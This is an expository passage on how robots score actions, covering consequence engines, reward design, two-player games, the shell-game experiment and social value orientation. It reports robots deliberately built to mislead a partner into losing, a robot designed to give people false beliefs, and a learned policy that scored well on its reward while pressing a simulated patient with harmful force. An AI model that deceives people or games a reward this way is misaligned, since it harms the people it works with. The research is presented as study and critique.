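# Cooperative and self-maximising robots: how action scores, models of human choice and game tests fit together

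## Background: robots that score actions, and people who also choose

A robot that works near people must decide many times a minute what to do next. One way to build such a robot is to have it give the predicted outcome of each available action a number, called the desirability score, and carry out the action with the highest score. Whether the robot helps a person, looks after itself or gets in the person's way depends largely on what goes into the score. It also depends on what the person chooses to do, which can make the same robot action useful or pointless.

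The subject draws on several fields. In the 2010s roboticists built "consequence engines", simulators that run alongside a robot's controller and test its possible actions before it moves. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, robots learn their behaviour by trial and error from a reward. Researchers in experimental economics and related fields use games with payoffs to study how two parties choose when each affects the other.

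### The score-and-act loop

The robot lists the actions open to it, predicts the outcome of each, scores each outcome and performs the action that scores best. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) stresses that acting changes both the surroundings and what the robot can observe next. The robot therefore has to repeat these steps after each action.

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) works through a small example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible moves. A simulator predicts where each move would leave the two of them, and the robot rates the danger to each of them as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision or 10 for a fall into the hole.

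| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

These are danger ratings, so lower is better. A robot that used only its own column would turn left or stand still, and the person would fall. Winfield and colleagues kept the same predictions but added a rule that checks the human's column first. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself; otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the person. Here the robot chooses "ahead right", even though that leads to a collision.

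The physical trials used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One carried the engine. Another stood in for the human, driving straight at a virtual hole that it could not detect but swerving away from obstacles, so the first robot could save it by getting in its way. Here a formula did the work of the if-then rule. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe it as a weighted sum of four things, which in schematic form comes to:

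score = *w*₁ × (closeness to goal) − *w*₂ × (danger to robot) − *w*₃ × (danger to human) + *w*₄ × (closeness to human in danger)

The weights *w* set how much each term matters, and the robot took the action with the highest total. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, write that such an engine typically simulates about 30 candidate actions, each ten seconds ahead, and repeats the whole cycle every half second.

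With one stand-in human, the robot headed it off on every run. With two, Dennis and colleagues report that it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. A 2014 blog post by Winfield, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the raw counts. In 33 runs, the robot saved one "human" 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there was time to save one. Videos showed that the robot failed because it set off towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost the time it needed to save either. The score had no term for finishing a rescue already under way, and the engine recomputed everything twice a second, so a small shift in positions could presumably reverse the ranking.

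To verify that such an engine chooses as intended, Dennis and colleagues also rewrote it for a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. They proved that the engine selects an action that leaves a human in the hole only when every other action would do so too. This proof covers how the engine ranks actions but guarantees little about people's safety. In a simplified world of five squares by five, one of the two simulated humans still fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move, made before it could detect any danger, took it to the far corner nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and that human. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it does not check whether a harmless move now will leave only bad ones later. Its choices also depend on the accuracy of its simulator and on priorities that somebody else has to set.

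Robots with the same machinery can have different priorities. In the corridor experiment described in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018), the robot used the engine to keep itself safe as it moved past five other moving robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) compares the e-puck engine with a successor on humanoid Nao robots, which kept the weighted sum but evaluated only a sample of the possible actions. In a shell game with robots of this family, changing one line of scoring code was enough to turn a helpful robot into a selfish or harmful one.

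Robots still use this loop, but many now predict with a learned "world model", typically a neural network that generates video of what the camera would show if the robot made a given movement. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes systems that use these predictions to rank candidate actions, reject some or filter out unsafe ones. In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), five versions of a trained controller each proposed movements for a simulated robot arm. A world model generated a video of each proposal's predicted result, a second network estimated the chance of success from each video, and the arm carried out the top-scoring proposal. On pick-and-place tasks, choosing a proposal at random succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% using an existing world model and 68.3% using a version trained to respond correctly to small changes in the action. Even a good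 scorer can pick the wrong action if the prediction is wrong, and here the last gain came from better prediction alone, because the controllers and the scorer were the same for both world models.

### Robots that learn from reward

Other robots do not compare predicted outcomes at the moment of acting. They follow a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, and they acquire it by reinforcement learning. During training the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so as to collect more. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), writes the quantity to maximise as an expected sum:

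*V*(*s*₀) = E[ *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *R*(*s*_T, *a*_T) ]

Here *s* is the situation at each step, *a* is the action the policy picks there, and *R* is the reward function. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a policy that reaches the reward sooner does better.

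A consequence engine computes its score every time the robot acts, so an edit to the formula changes the robot's behaviour on the next cycle. By contrast, an agent uses a reward during training, and the finished policy can run without it. Changing the reward has no effect until the agent has trained on the new one.

In both designs, though, the robot's behaviour is driven by a number that somebody chose, although sometimes the designer chooses only the procedure that produces it. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists the usual sources of rewards: engineers write them by hand, compute them from the geometry of the task, infer them from expert behaviour, learn them from human preferences, or ask a language model to write the reward code.

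The choice of reward can greatly affect how well a robot learns a task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, a robot trains on it, and the model revises the reward based on the result. Most such rewards are weighted sums, much like the e-puck's score. In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for the same task, pressing a button with a simulated arm. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. A high total also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. A policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch did well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

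Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a summed reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for this to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. Dennis and Fisher have a more practical doubt about whether a single number can capture everything a designer cares about. Human well-being is hard to write as a function, so programmers substitute features they can measure, such as distance from danger, and must then decide how to balance them.

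### When the person chooses too

In the hole example, the person walked in a straight line and only the robot made choices. People usually react to the robot, and a game is the natural way to model this. A game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A small table is enough to describe a game with two players. In the invented examples below, each row is a robot action, each column is a human action, and each cell gives the robot's payoff followed by the human's.

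Suppose the two are carrying a table towards a pair of doorways, of which the left is wider. Their interests are the same.

| | Human: left door | Human: right door |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot: left door** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot: right door** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The robot should head for the same door as the person, even if the person chooses the right-hand door, which is worse for both. A player's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other player does. So even when the robot and the person agree completely about what is good, each one's best response depends on what the other does.

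This problem arose in Winfield's "pedestrian experiment", in which two robots approached each other, each with its own consequence engine predicting that the other would carry straight on. In four of five runs they passed cleanly. In the fifth, both turned into each other's path at the same moment and did the little dance people do on pavements before getting by. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but each engine's forecast was clearly wrong because the other robot was also acting on a forecast.

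The robot could also play a children's game in which it guards one of two exits while the person tries to slip out through the other. In this game, whatever one side gains, the other loses.

| | Human: left exit | Human: right exit |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot: left exit** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Robot: right exit** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The robot again does best by matching the person's choice, but the person now does best when the robot fails to match it, so the person has a reason to be unpredictable.

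Most encounters lie somewhere between. Let the two meet in a narrow corridor, where each can give way or push ahead.

| | Human: give way | Human: push ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot: give way** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Robot: push ahead** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The robot and the person both prefer mutual courtesy to a collision, but each would gain by pushing ahead if the other gave way. To maximise its own payoff, the robot should push ahead if the person gives way and give way if the person pushes ahead. This mixed-motive game is known as Chicken. It is also a social dilemma as defined in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), because mutual cooperation has a higher payoff (3) than mutual defection (0), being exploited (1), or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2.5 on average).

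The best action usually depends on the other player, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it does not. The corridor game becomes one if a player scores 0 for being exploited and 1 for a collision, instead of the reverse. The robot and the person then each score more by pushing ahead, whatever the other does, so if both maximise their own scores they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

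Games of pure conflict, such as chess and poker, are relatively rare. If games are distinguished only by the order in which each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 with two players and two actions each. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) points out that the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest. Machine learning had studied pure conflict disproportionately often. By a rough keyword count, 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

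The corridor table also shows how the robot's score and the game fit together, and it raises three questions whose answers determine how the robot treats a person. One is what the score counts. A robot that counts only the first number in each cell does the opposite of whatever it expects the person to do, while one that counts only the second always gives way, because that leaves the person better off in either column.

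Robots that score actions also differ in how they predict a person's choice. The e-puck engine assumed that the other party would keep its speed and direction. In some later trials, Winfield let the robot call out "danger!" If the other party answered that it had understood, the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and left it alone. Other models, such as Boltzmann choice, treat people as likely, but not certain, to take the better option.

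The last is how to tell whether the robot gives any weight to the person's wishes. One courteous act is not enough evidence, because a robot that gives way in the corridor may be counting the person's payoff, or it may be counting only its own and predicting that the person will push ahead. Even a long record of giving way is ambiguous, because a robot with a fixed habit of stepping aside would produce the same record. To tell these robots apart, an experimenter has to change what the person wants or does, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the robot's action changes.

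## The shell-game experiment: one scoring rule, three robots

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) put one robot through one game and changed only the line of code that turns predicted outcomes into a desirability score. With the first version of that line, the robot helped its partner win. With the second, it went for the prize itself, and with the third, it led a partner who was about to win into losing. The robot's sensors, body and forecasts stayed the same. Two separate robots tend to differ in these as well, so comparing a helpful one with a selfish one usually reveals little about their scores.

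### The game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under a cup and a player bets on where it is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player with a robot assistant, Walter, whose X-ray vision reveals the ball. Walter can point to the right cup, point to the wrong cup, or uncover the ball before the player chooses.

The laboratory version had two large buttons, one correct and one wrong, on the floor of an arena 3 metres by 2.5. The two players were Naos, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall, which pressed a button by walking onto it. For either player, pressing the correct button counted as a reward and pressing the wrong one as a penalty. The blue robot was the assistant and carried the scoring code. The red robot stood in for the person, and Vanderelst and Winfield call it "the human" and "she".

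Before each trial, both robots walked to fixed starting positions, and the experimenters told the assistant which button was correct. They also set which button the human would head for, since a player with no information can only guess. The assistant started with no goal of its own, so it stood still until its scoring code made it move or point. It stood between the two buttons, according to a blog post about the experiment, *The Dark side of Ethical Robots* (Winfield, 2016).

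The e-pucks in the earlier rescue trials could intervene only by driving into someone's way. Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, explains that the team wanted a humanoid robot, the Nao, because it could also speak and gesture, although Vanderelst then had to rebuild the whole consequence engine. The first Nao trials still relied on blocking. In the shell game, the robot could also point, which let it redirect the human without touching her or standing in her path.

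### How the robot scored its actions

About once a second the robot considered the same five actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right one. For each action, a simple simulation predicted where the two players would end up.

To start the simulation, the robot guessed which button the human was heading for. It measured the angle between her direction of movement and the direction to each button, and chose the button with the smaller angle. This method cannot classify a person as undecided, so someone walking slightly to the left of the midline counts as having chosen the left button, just like someone one step away from it.

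The robot then extended both players' paths at their estimated speeds. Each Nao had an obstacle-avoidance routine that stopped it when another robot came close, so if the paths would bring the two within 0.5 m of each other, the simulation predicted that both would stop there. Otherwise, it predicted that each would reach its goal. If the robot pointed to a button, the simulation assumed that the human would believe it, drop her current goal and walk to that button.

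Every prediction therefore came down to two final positions. The robot converted each position into a number between 0 and 1, using the player's final distance *d* from the wrong button, in metres:

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A player standing on the wrong button (*d* = 0) scores about 0.076, one half a metre away scores 0.924, and one 1.5 m away scores 0.999996. The curve came from the team's earlier Nao trials. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes those trials, in which *d* was the distance from a dangerous place and the robot had to keep its partner away from it. In the shell game, the wrong button replaced the dangerous place, so the formula measures only a player's distance from the wrong button and has no term for reaching the correct one. A player who stands in the middle of the floor and presses nothing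 scores almost as much as one who presses the correct button.

Each action now had two numbers, one for the human's predicted position and one for the robot's. The line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed combines them into a single score:

| Robot | Score of an action |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | *q* of the human |
| Self-maximising | *q* of the robot |
| Aggressive | −*q* of the human |

Vanderelst and Winfield call the altruistic robot "ethical". They call the self-maximising one "egoistic" in 2016 and mostly "competitive" in the conference version, also titled *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). In all three robots, the scoring code took control and enforced the top-scoring action if the highest and lowest of the five scores differed by more than 0.2.

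### One trial by hand

The positions in this example trial are made up. The buttons are 1.5 m apart, and the human starts 1.5 m from each. The robot stands on the far side of the buttons from the human, 1 m from each button. The walking speeds are the maximum values from the earlier Nao trials, which *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) gives as about 0.03 m/s for the human and 0.08 m/s for the robot. At these speeds, the robot can reach either button in 12.5 seconds, while the human needs 50.

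Suppose she sets off for the wrong button. She is moving at an angle of 0° to the line to that button and 60° to the line to the other, so the robot infers her goal correctly. If the robot does nothing or walks to the correct button, she reaches the wrong one and loses. If it walks to the wrong button, it gets there first and she has to stop half a metre short. If it points to the correct button, she turns and goes there, and if it points to the wrong one, she carries on. The highest score in each of the last three columns is in bold.

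| Robot's action | Human's *d* | Robot's *d* | Altruistic score | Self-maximising score | Aggressive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 0.076 | 0.9994 | **−0.076** |
| Walk to correct button | 0 | 1.5 | 0.076 | **0.999996** | **−0.076** |
| Walk to wrong button | 0.5 | 0 | 0.924 | 0.076 | −0.924 |
| Point to correct button | 1.5 | 1.0 | **0.999996** | 0.9994 | −0.999996 |
| Point to wrong button | 0 | 1.0 | 0.076 | 0.9994 | **−0.076** |

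The altruistic robot points to the correct button. Its second choice would be to stand on the wrong button, where its body would block her from using it. The robot would take the penalty, but this would not lower its score, because the score does not include its own outcome.

The self-maximising robot walks to the correct button, although it scores walking only slightly higher (0.999996) than standing still (0.9994). It walks because it chooses the action with the highest score, however small the difference.

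Three of the aggressive robot's actions tie because she is already on her way to losing, and nothing it can do would make her outcome worse.

If she sets off for the correct button instead and the robot walks there too, the robot arrives first and she stops half a metre short, about 1.32 m from the wrong button.

| Robot's action | Human's *d* | Robot's *d* | Altruistic score | Self-maximising score | Aggressive score |
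|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.5 | 1.0 | **0.999996** | 0.9994 | −0.999996 |
| Walk to correct button | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.99998 | **0.999996** | −0.99998 |
| Walk to wrong button | 1.5 | 0 | **0.999996** | 0.076 | −0.999996 |
| Point to correct button | 1.5 | 1.0 | **0.999996** | 0.9994 | −0.999996 |
| Point to wrong button | 0 | 1.0 | 0.076 | 0.9994 | **−0.076** |

This time the aggressive robot has a single best action, pointing to the wrong button, and the altruistic robot has three actions tied for best. The self-maximising robot again walks to the correct button. This blocks the human, who gets no reward, yet the formula still gives her a score of 0.99998 because she is far from the wrong button.

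The shape of the curve does not affect these rankings, because each of the three rules uses only one of the two numbers and *q* always rises with *d*. The robot could have compared the distances directly. Vanderelst and Winfield say they picked the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily in the earlier trials, and that other values gave similar results. That check mattered because the robot sometimes added the two players' numbers together in those trials, and a sum depends on how much a metre changes each number. The shell game uses only the extreme cases, but a robot could weigh the two outcomes in any proportion, which researchers describe with an angle called social value orientation.

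### What the robots did

Vanderelst and Winfield plotted three runs for each robot and each first choice by the human, 18 in all. The results were:

| Robot | Human first heads for the correct button | Human first heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Does nothing, and she reaches the correct button | Points to the correct button, and she switches to it |
| Self-maximising | Walks to the correct button and blocks her | Walks to the correct button, and she goes on to the wrong one |
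| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button, and she switches to it | Does nothing, and she reaches the wrong button |

The robot acted in exactly the four cases that have a single winner in the worked example. For one of them, Winfield's blog post describes the self-maximising robot ignoring a human who has chosen wrongly and heading "to that button", which would be the wrong one. The labels on the published plots show it going to the correct button, which is consistent with the formula, since walking to the wrong button scores only 0.076.

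The two cases of doing nothing are harder to explain. The 0.2 margin is meant to leave the robot alone when there is little to gain, but it never has that effect in this game. The list always includes pointing to the correct button and pointing to the wrong one, and the simulation assumes that the human obeys both, so the best and worst scores for her are always about 0.92 apart. The self-maximising robot has a similar gap between walking to one button and walking to the other. The margin did matter in one of the earlier Nao trials, where the human ordered the robot to a dangerous spot. The score in that trial left out the robot's own safety, so every action scored the same and the robot followed the order.

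The published method has no rule for breaking ties. The most likely reason the robot stood still in the tied cases is that "do nothing" comes first when Vanderelst and Winfield list the five actions, and many standard routines for finding a maximum return the first of several equal values. The 2017 architecture paper uses a different margin, requiring the best action to beat the next best by at least 0.2. That would also explain why the robot stood still, but in the worked example it would have stopped the self-maximising robot from walking at all. It would also have stopped the altruistic robot from pointing, because blocking scores almost as high.

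When the human is already heading for the wrong button, the aggressive robot scores the same for standing still as for walking to the correct button and collecting the reward. Vanderelst and Winfield write that it never approaches the correct button because it is not motivated by its own gain, but a different tie-break could have produced a robot that let the human lose and also won.

### Predicting her and valuing her outcome

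All three robots ran the same prediction code, which inferred the human's goal, extended her path and simulated her response to pointing. They differed only in how they used the result.

The self-maximising robot's score has no term for her. It predicts her path only because she may be in its way. In the worked example, if she were going to reach the correct button first, the robot would have to stop half a metre short of it, about 1.17 m from the wrong button. Its score for walking there would fall from 0.999996 to 0.9999, which is still higher than its score for staying put. With these positions, her movements can change the robot's predicted final position but not its choice. This fits the trials, in which the robot went to the correct button wherever she was heading.

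Vanderelst and Winfield say that this robot "completely disregards her preferences". However, the experiment varied where she first walked, not her preferences. In every trial, the code assumed that she wanted to avoid the wrong button. The altruistic robot also acts on what its programmers assumed she wanted. If a player wanted to lose, perhaps to let a child win, it would still wave her over to the correct button.

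"Competitive" is also a slightly misleading name for the self-maximising robot. It blocks the human when she is right, but its score doesn't reward the blocking itself. A robot built to beat her might score its own number minus hers. In the second table above, that robot would point to the wrong button, which keeps its own number at 0.9994 and lowers hers to 0.076. The self-maximising robot could have done the same but did not, because misleading her would not have raised its own number.

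The aggressive robot depends on predicting the person just as much as the altruistic one does. Both rank the five actions by her predicted outcome, the altruistic robot from best to worst and the aggressive robot from worst to best, and both changed what they did when she changed direction. A robot's close attention to a person is therefore poor evidence that it is trying to help her. An altruistic robot standing still because she is right looks exactly like an aggressive robot standing still because she is wrong, and an onlooker would need to know where the ball is to tell them apart.

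Even an observer who knows where the ball is could not always tell the altruistic robot from the aggressive one. If someone gave the altruistic robot the wrong answer at the start of the trial, it would direct a human heading for the correct button to the wrong one, and do nothing if she was already heading there. The aggressive robot does the same when it has the right answer, so the observer would have to inspect the robots' code or inputs to tell them apart.

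The robot is "aggressive" only in that its scoring rule contains a minus sign, and the word can suggest more than that. Fabio Fossa, one of the contributors to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), warns about describing machines in terms that normally apply to human beings. The same caution applies to deception. Winfield, in the 2018 survey that also covers the corridor trials, describes the altered robot as "mendacious (deceptive)", but accepts that robots of this kind do not know about minds. In the prediction code, the human will take the pointed-out button to be correct, but the simulation represents this belief only as a new destination. Winfield also describes a robot built by Gray and Breazeal that came closer to deception in the ordinary sense. It simulated how a person was likely to perceive its actions, and chose actions that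 would give the person a false belief about what it was doing.

Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising", and the hand calculation supports this, since the direction of every clear choice follows from the formula. The trials add a working demonstration on moving, physical robots with a continually updated forecast. The change was so small partly because they had put prediction and evaluation in separate modules. They listed as an advantage of this design that people could put different ethics on the same robot to suit different circumstances. The separation makes the scoring rule easy both to inspect and to replace. They themselves make a more general argument about misuse, that helping and harming a person require the same cognitive machinery, so anyone who builds a helpful robot also makes a harmful one easier to build.

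### How far the trials reach

Three runs per condition are enough to show that the robot can behave in a certain way, but far too few to estimate how often it would fail. The e-puck robot succeeded in every run with one stand-in human but not in every run with two, so success in a simple layout is weak evidence of success in a harder one. The correct button was also on the left in all 18 plotted runs, so a robot that always walked left would have produced the same plots as the self-maximising one. The published formula makes that explanation very unlikely, but swapping the buttons would have tested it directly.

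The robot also had a lot of help. The experimenters gave it the correct answer, so it never had to work out which outcome was good. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on both players' helmets 30 times a second, and a desktop computer controlled the robots over a wireless link. The system did not learn, so if the human had ignored the robot's advice in one trial, the robot would have been just as confident that she would follow it in the next.

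No person took part in the experiment, and this matters most for pointing. The red robot was programmed to walk to its first choice unless the assistant blocked it or pointed to the other button. The same people wrote both the red robot's response and the assistant's prediction of it, so the prediction was almost certain to be right. A real player might overlook the gesture, misread it, or suspect that the assistant was working for the swindler.

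The worked trial gives an idea of how much depends on this. Say that she is heading for the wrong button and follows the robot's pointing with probability *p*. If she ignores it, she ends up on the wrong button. The altruistic robot's expected score for pointing to the correct button is then

0.999996*p* + 0.076(1 − *p*)

Blocking her by standing on the wrong button scores 0.924, whatever she thinks of the robot's advice. Pointing scores higher on average only if *p* is above about 0.92. If she took the advice nine times out of ten, the robot would score higher by walking over and blocking her. The exact threshold depends on the shape of the curve, which matters once the robot has to average over outcomes.

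The published robot would not make that switch. Its simulation sets *p* to 1, so in each cycle it would predict that pointing was about to work, even while the human walked past its outstretched arm. In the worked trial, it would have about 20 seconds to detect that she was not turning and still reach the wrong button in time to block her. It cannot do so because each cycle starts afresh from her current position and direction. The aggressive robot has the same weakness, and its advice would not harm a player who distrusted it.

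Later work by the same circle changed how the robot evaluates actions more than how it predicts their outcomes. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the single score with explicit logical rules, partly because people often find it hard to extract an explanation from a utility function. They also added a recorder that logs the robot's reasoning, and formally verified that its decisions follow the rules. Their robot still relies on built-in assumptions about how a person will act, which they call "a crude form of theory of mind". None of this work has become a product. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), a published talk, Winfield said that there were still no real-world ethical robots and probably would not be any for some years.

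## How much the other's payoff counts

Each robot in the shell game counted only one outcome, either the human's or its own. A robot can also count both, in any proportion, and psychologists have a standard notation for that proportion.

### One angle for the whole range

Social value orientation (SVO) is an angle, θ, that sets the weights on the two payoffs:

total = cos(θ) × own payoff + sin(θ) × other's payoff

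*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) takes the formula from the psychologists Liebrand and McClintock, who used it in the 1980s to measure how people differ. At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the robot's own payoff counts and the robot is self-maximising. At 90° only the other's payoff counts, which makes the robot altruistic, and at −90° that payoff counts negatively, which makes it aggressive. At 45° both payoffs count equally, which *Role Play* (2024), a paper on learning agents, calls "prosocial".

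The possible angles form a ring. An agent with an angle beyond 90° in either direction would try to lower its own payoff. Calderone and Oishi (2024) exclude that half as abnormal in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*.

Suppose a robot has five options, with the invented payoffs below. The last five columns give the total at each angle, with the highest in bold.

| Option | Own payoff | Other's payoff | 90° | 45° | 0° | −45° | −90° |
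|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | **9** | 7.8 | 2 | −4.9 | −9 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | **9.9** | 7 | 0 | −7 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9.2 | **9** | 3.5 | −4 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5.7 | 7 | **4.2** | −1 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 | **0** |

At −45° the total is proportional to the robot's own payoff minus the other's, so the robot maximises its lead. This is competition in the strict sense, which differs from self-maximising. The self-maximising robot takes option C and gives no weight to the 4 points the other receives. The competitive robot takes option D, giving up 2 of its own points to reduce the other's payoff by 3. The aggressive robot gives up 7 points to take away all 4 of the other's points.

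Papers use these names inconsistently. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, define a competitive player as one that maximises the distance between the two payoffs, as this report does. But Calderone and Oishi, in their diagram of the ring, put "purely competitive" at −90°, where the player's own payoff has no weight.

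Between −90° and 90°, dividing the total by cos(θ) leaves the ranking of the options unchanged and gives a simpler form:

own payoff + *w* × other's payoff, where *w* = tan(θ)

The weight *w* is 0 for a self-maximising robot, 1 at 45° and −1 at −45°, and grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°. In the table, the robot chooses option B at every angle from about 34° to 68°, so a designer could double the weight without changing the robot's choice. But a small adjustment near either end of that range would change it.

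### The weight in a prisoner's dilemma

The same kind of jump appears in games. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If the robot also counts the partner's payoff with weight *w*, its totals become:

| Robot's action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
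| Cooperate | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + *w* |

Against a cooperating partner, the robot does better by cooperating if 3 + 3*w* is more than 5, which requires *w* above 2/3. Against a defecting partner, it does better by cooperating if 5*w* is more than 1 + *w*, which requires *w* above 1/4. Whatever the partner does, defection is best if *w* is below 1/4 and cooperation is best if *w* is above 2/3. As angles, these thresholds are about 14° and 34°.

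Between the two thresholds, the robot should do the opposite of what its partner does. At *w* = 1/2, the partner's points count half as much as the robot's own. Defecting against a cooperator scores 5 and cooperating scores 4.5, because the robot's gain of 2 points outweighs half the partner's loss of 3. Against a defector, cooperating scores 2.5 and defecting scores 1.5, because half the partner's gain of 4 points outweighs the robot's loss of 1. The moderately altruistic robot is therefore playing Chicken, like the two parties in the corridor. If two such robots meet, the game has a stable outcome in which one exploits the other, although both give each other's payoff the same weight.

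McKee and colleagues describe this change using interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. The rules of a game set a "given matrix" of payoffs. Each player transforms this matrix according to its own preferences, then acts on the resulting "effective matrix".

The width of the middle range depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator falls from 5 to 4, both thresholds move to 1/3 and the range disappears. So no single weight makes a robot cooperative in general, even among games with the same basic structure.

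### Caring about the gap

A robot could instead care about how evenly the payoffs fall. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people care about equity, to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not in one-to-one bargaining. Fehr and Charness (2024) describe a large literature since then that documents such social preferences in people. For two players, Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion is:

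total = own payoff − α × (amount by which the player is behind) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead)

Only one of the two amounts can be above zero at a time. The model assumes that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. It also assumes that β is less than 1.

Suppose that α is 1/2 and the robot can have 3 points while its partner has 9. The robot is 6 points behind, and half of that gap is subtracted from its payoff, so its total is 3 − 3 = 0. If another option gives each of them 2 points, the total is 2, and the robot takes it, even though this leaves the robot with 1 point fewer and its partner with 7 fewer. No altruistic robot would do this. With a weight of 1/3 on the partner's payoff, for example, the first option scores 6 and the second about 2.7.

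The two models are closely related, however. When an inequity-averse player is ahead, its total is (1 − β) × own + β × other's, which is altruism with a weight of β/(1 − β). When it is behind, its total is (1 + α) × own − α × other's, which is a mild form of competition with a weight of −α/(1 + α). With the numbers above, the robot's weight is 1/3 when it is ahead and −1/3 when it is behind, which correspond to angles of about 18° and −18°.

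In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an inequity-averse robot cooperates with a cooperator if β is above 0.4, because the 5-point gap then takes more than 2 points off the value of defecting. It never cooperates with a defector, because it would earn nothing and fall behind. With β above 0.4, it therefore copies its partner, while an altruist that gives its partner's payoff a moderate weight does the opposite of its partner.

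### What social terms do to learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent can have a social term in its reward, but the designer must decide how to build it in. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes two ways of using the angle. One is the weighted total above. The other, which McKee and colleagues used, subtracts a penalty when the actual split of rewards differs from a target angle:

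total = own reward − *k* × |target angle − actual angle|

The tangent of the actual angle is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and *k* sets the size of the penalty. A target of 45° is closer to a preference for equality than to concern for the others' welfare, because the penalty is zero whenever everyone earns the same, even if everyone earns very little.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, the agents collected apples that grew back only if they left some on each patch. In Cleanup, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clean a river, which earned no reward. The table gives the average total reward for a group.

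| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Self-maximising agents stripped the patches and left the river dirty. Agents with a target of 45° did little better, perhaps because a group of equally selfish agents already splits rewards roughly evenly and so incurs almost no penalty. McKee and colleagues also tuned the size of the penalty only on altruistic populations, which may have inflated the 90° result. Altruistic populations earned more in total, but a small share of the agents received most of the reward.

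In *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021) use a small game to isolate how altruism can lead to such lopsided results. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the first player has an extra action, "sacrifice". Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| First player's action | Second player defects | Second player cooperates |
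|---|---|---|
| Defect | 5, 5 | 15, 0 |
| Cooperate | 0, 15 | 10, 10 |
| Sacrifice | 0, 21 | 0, 21 |

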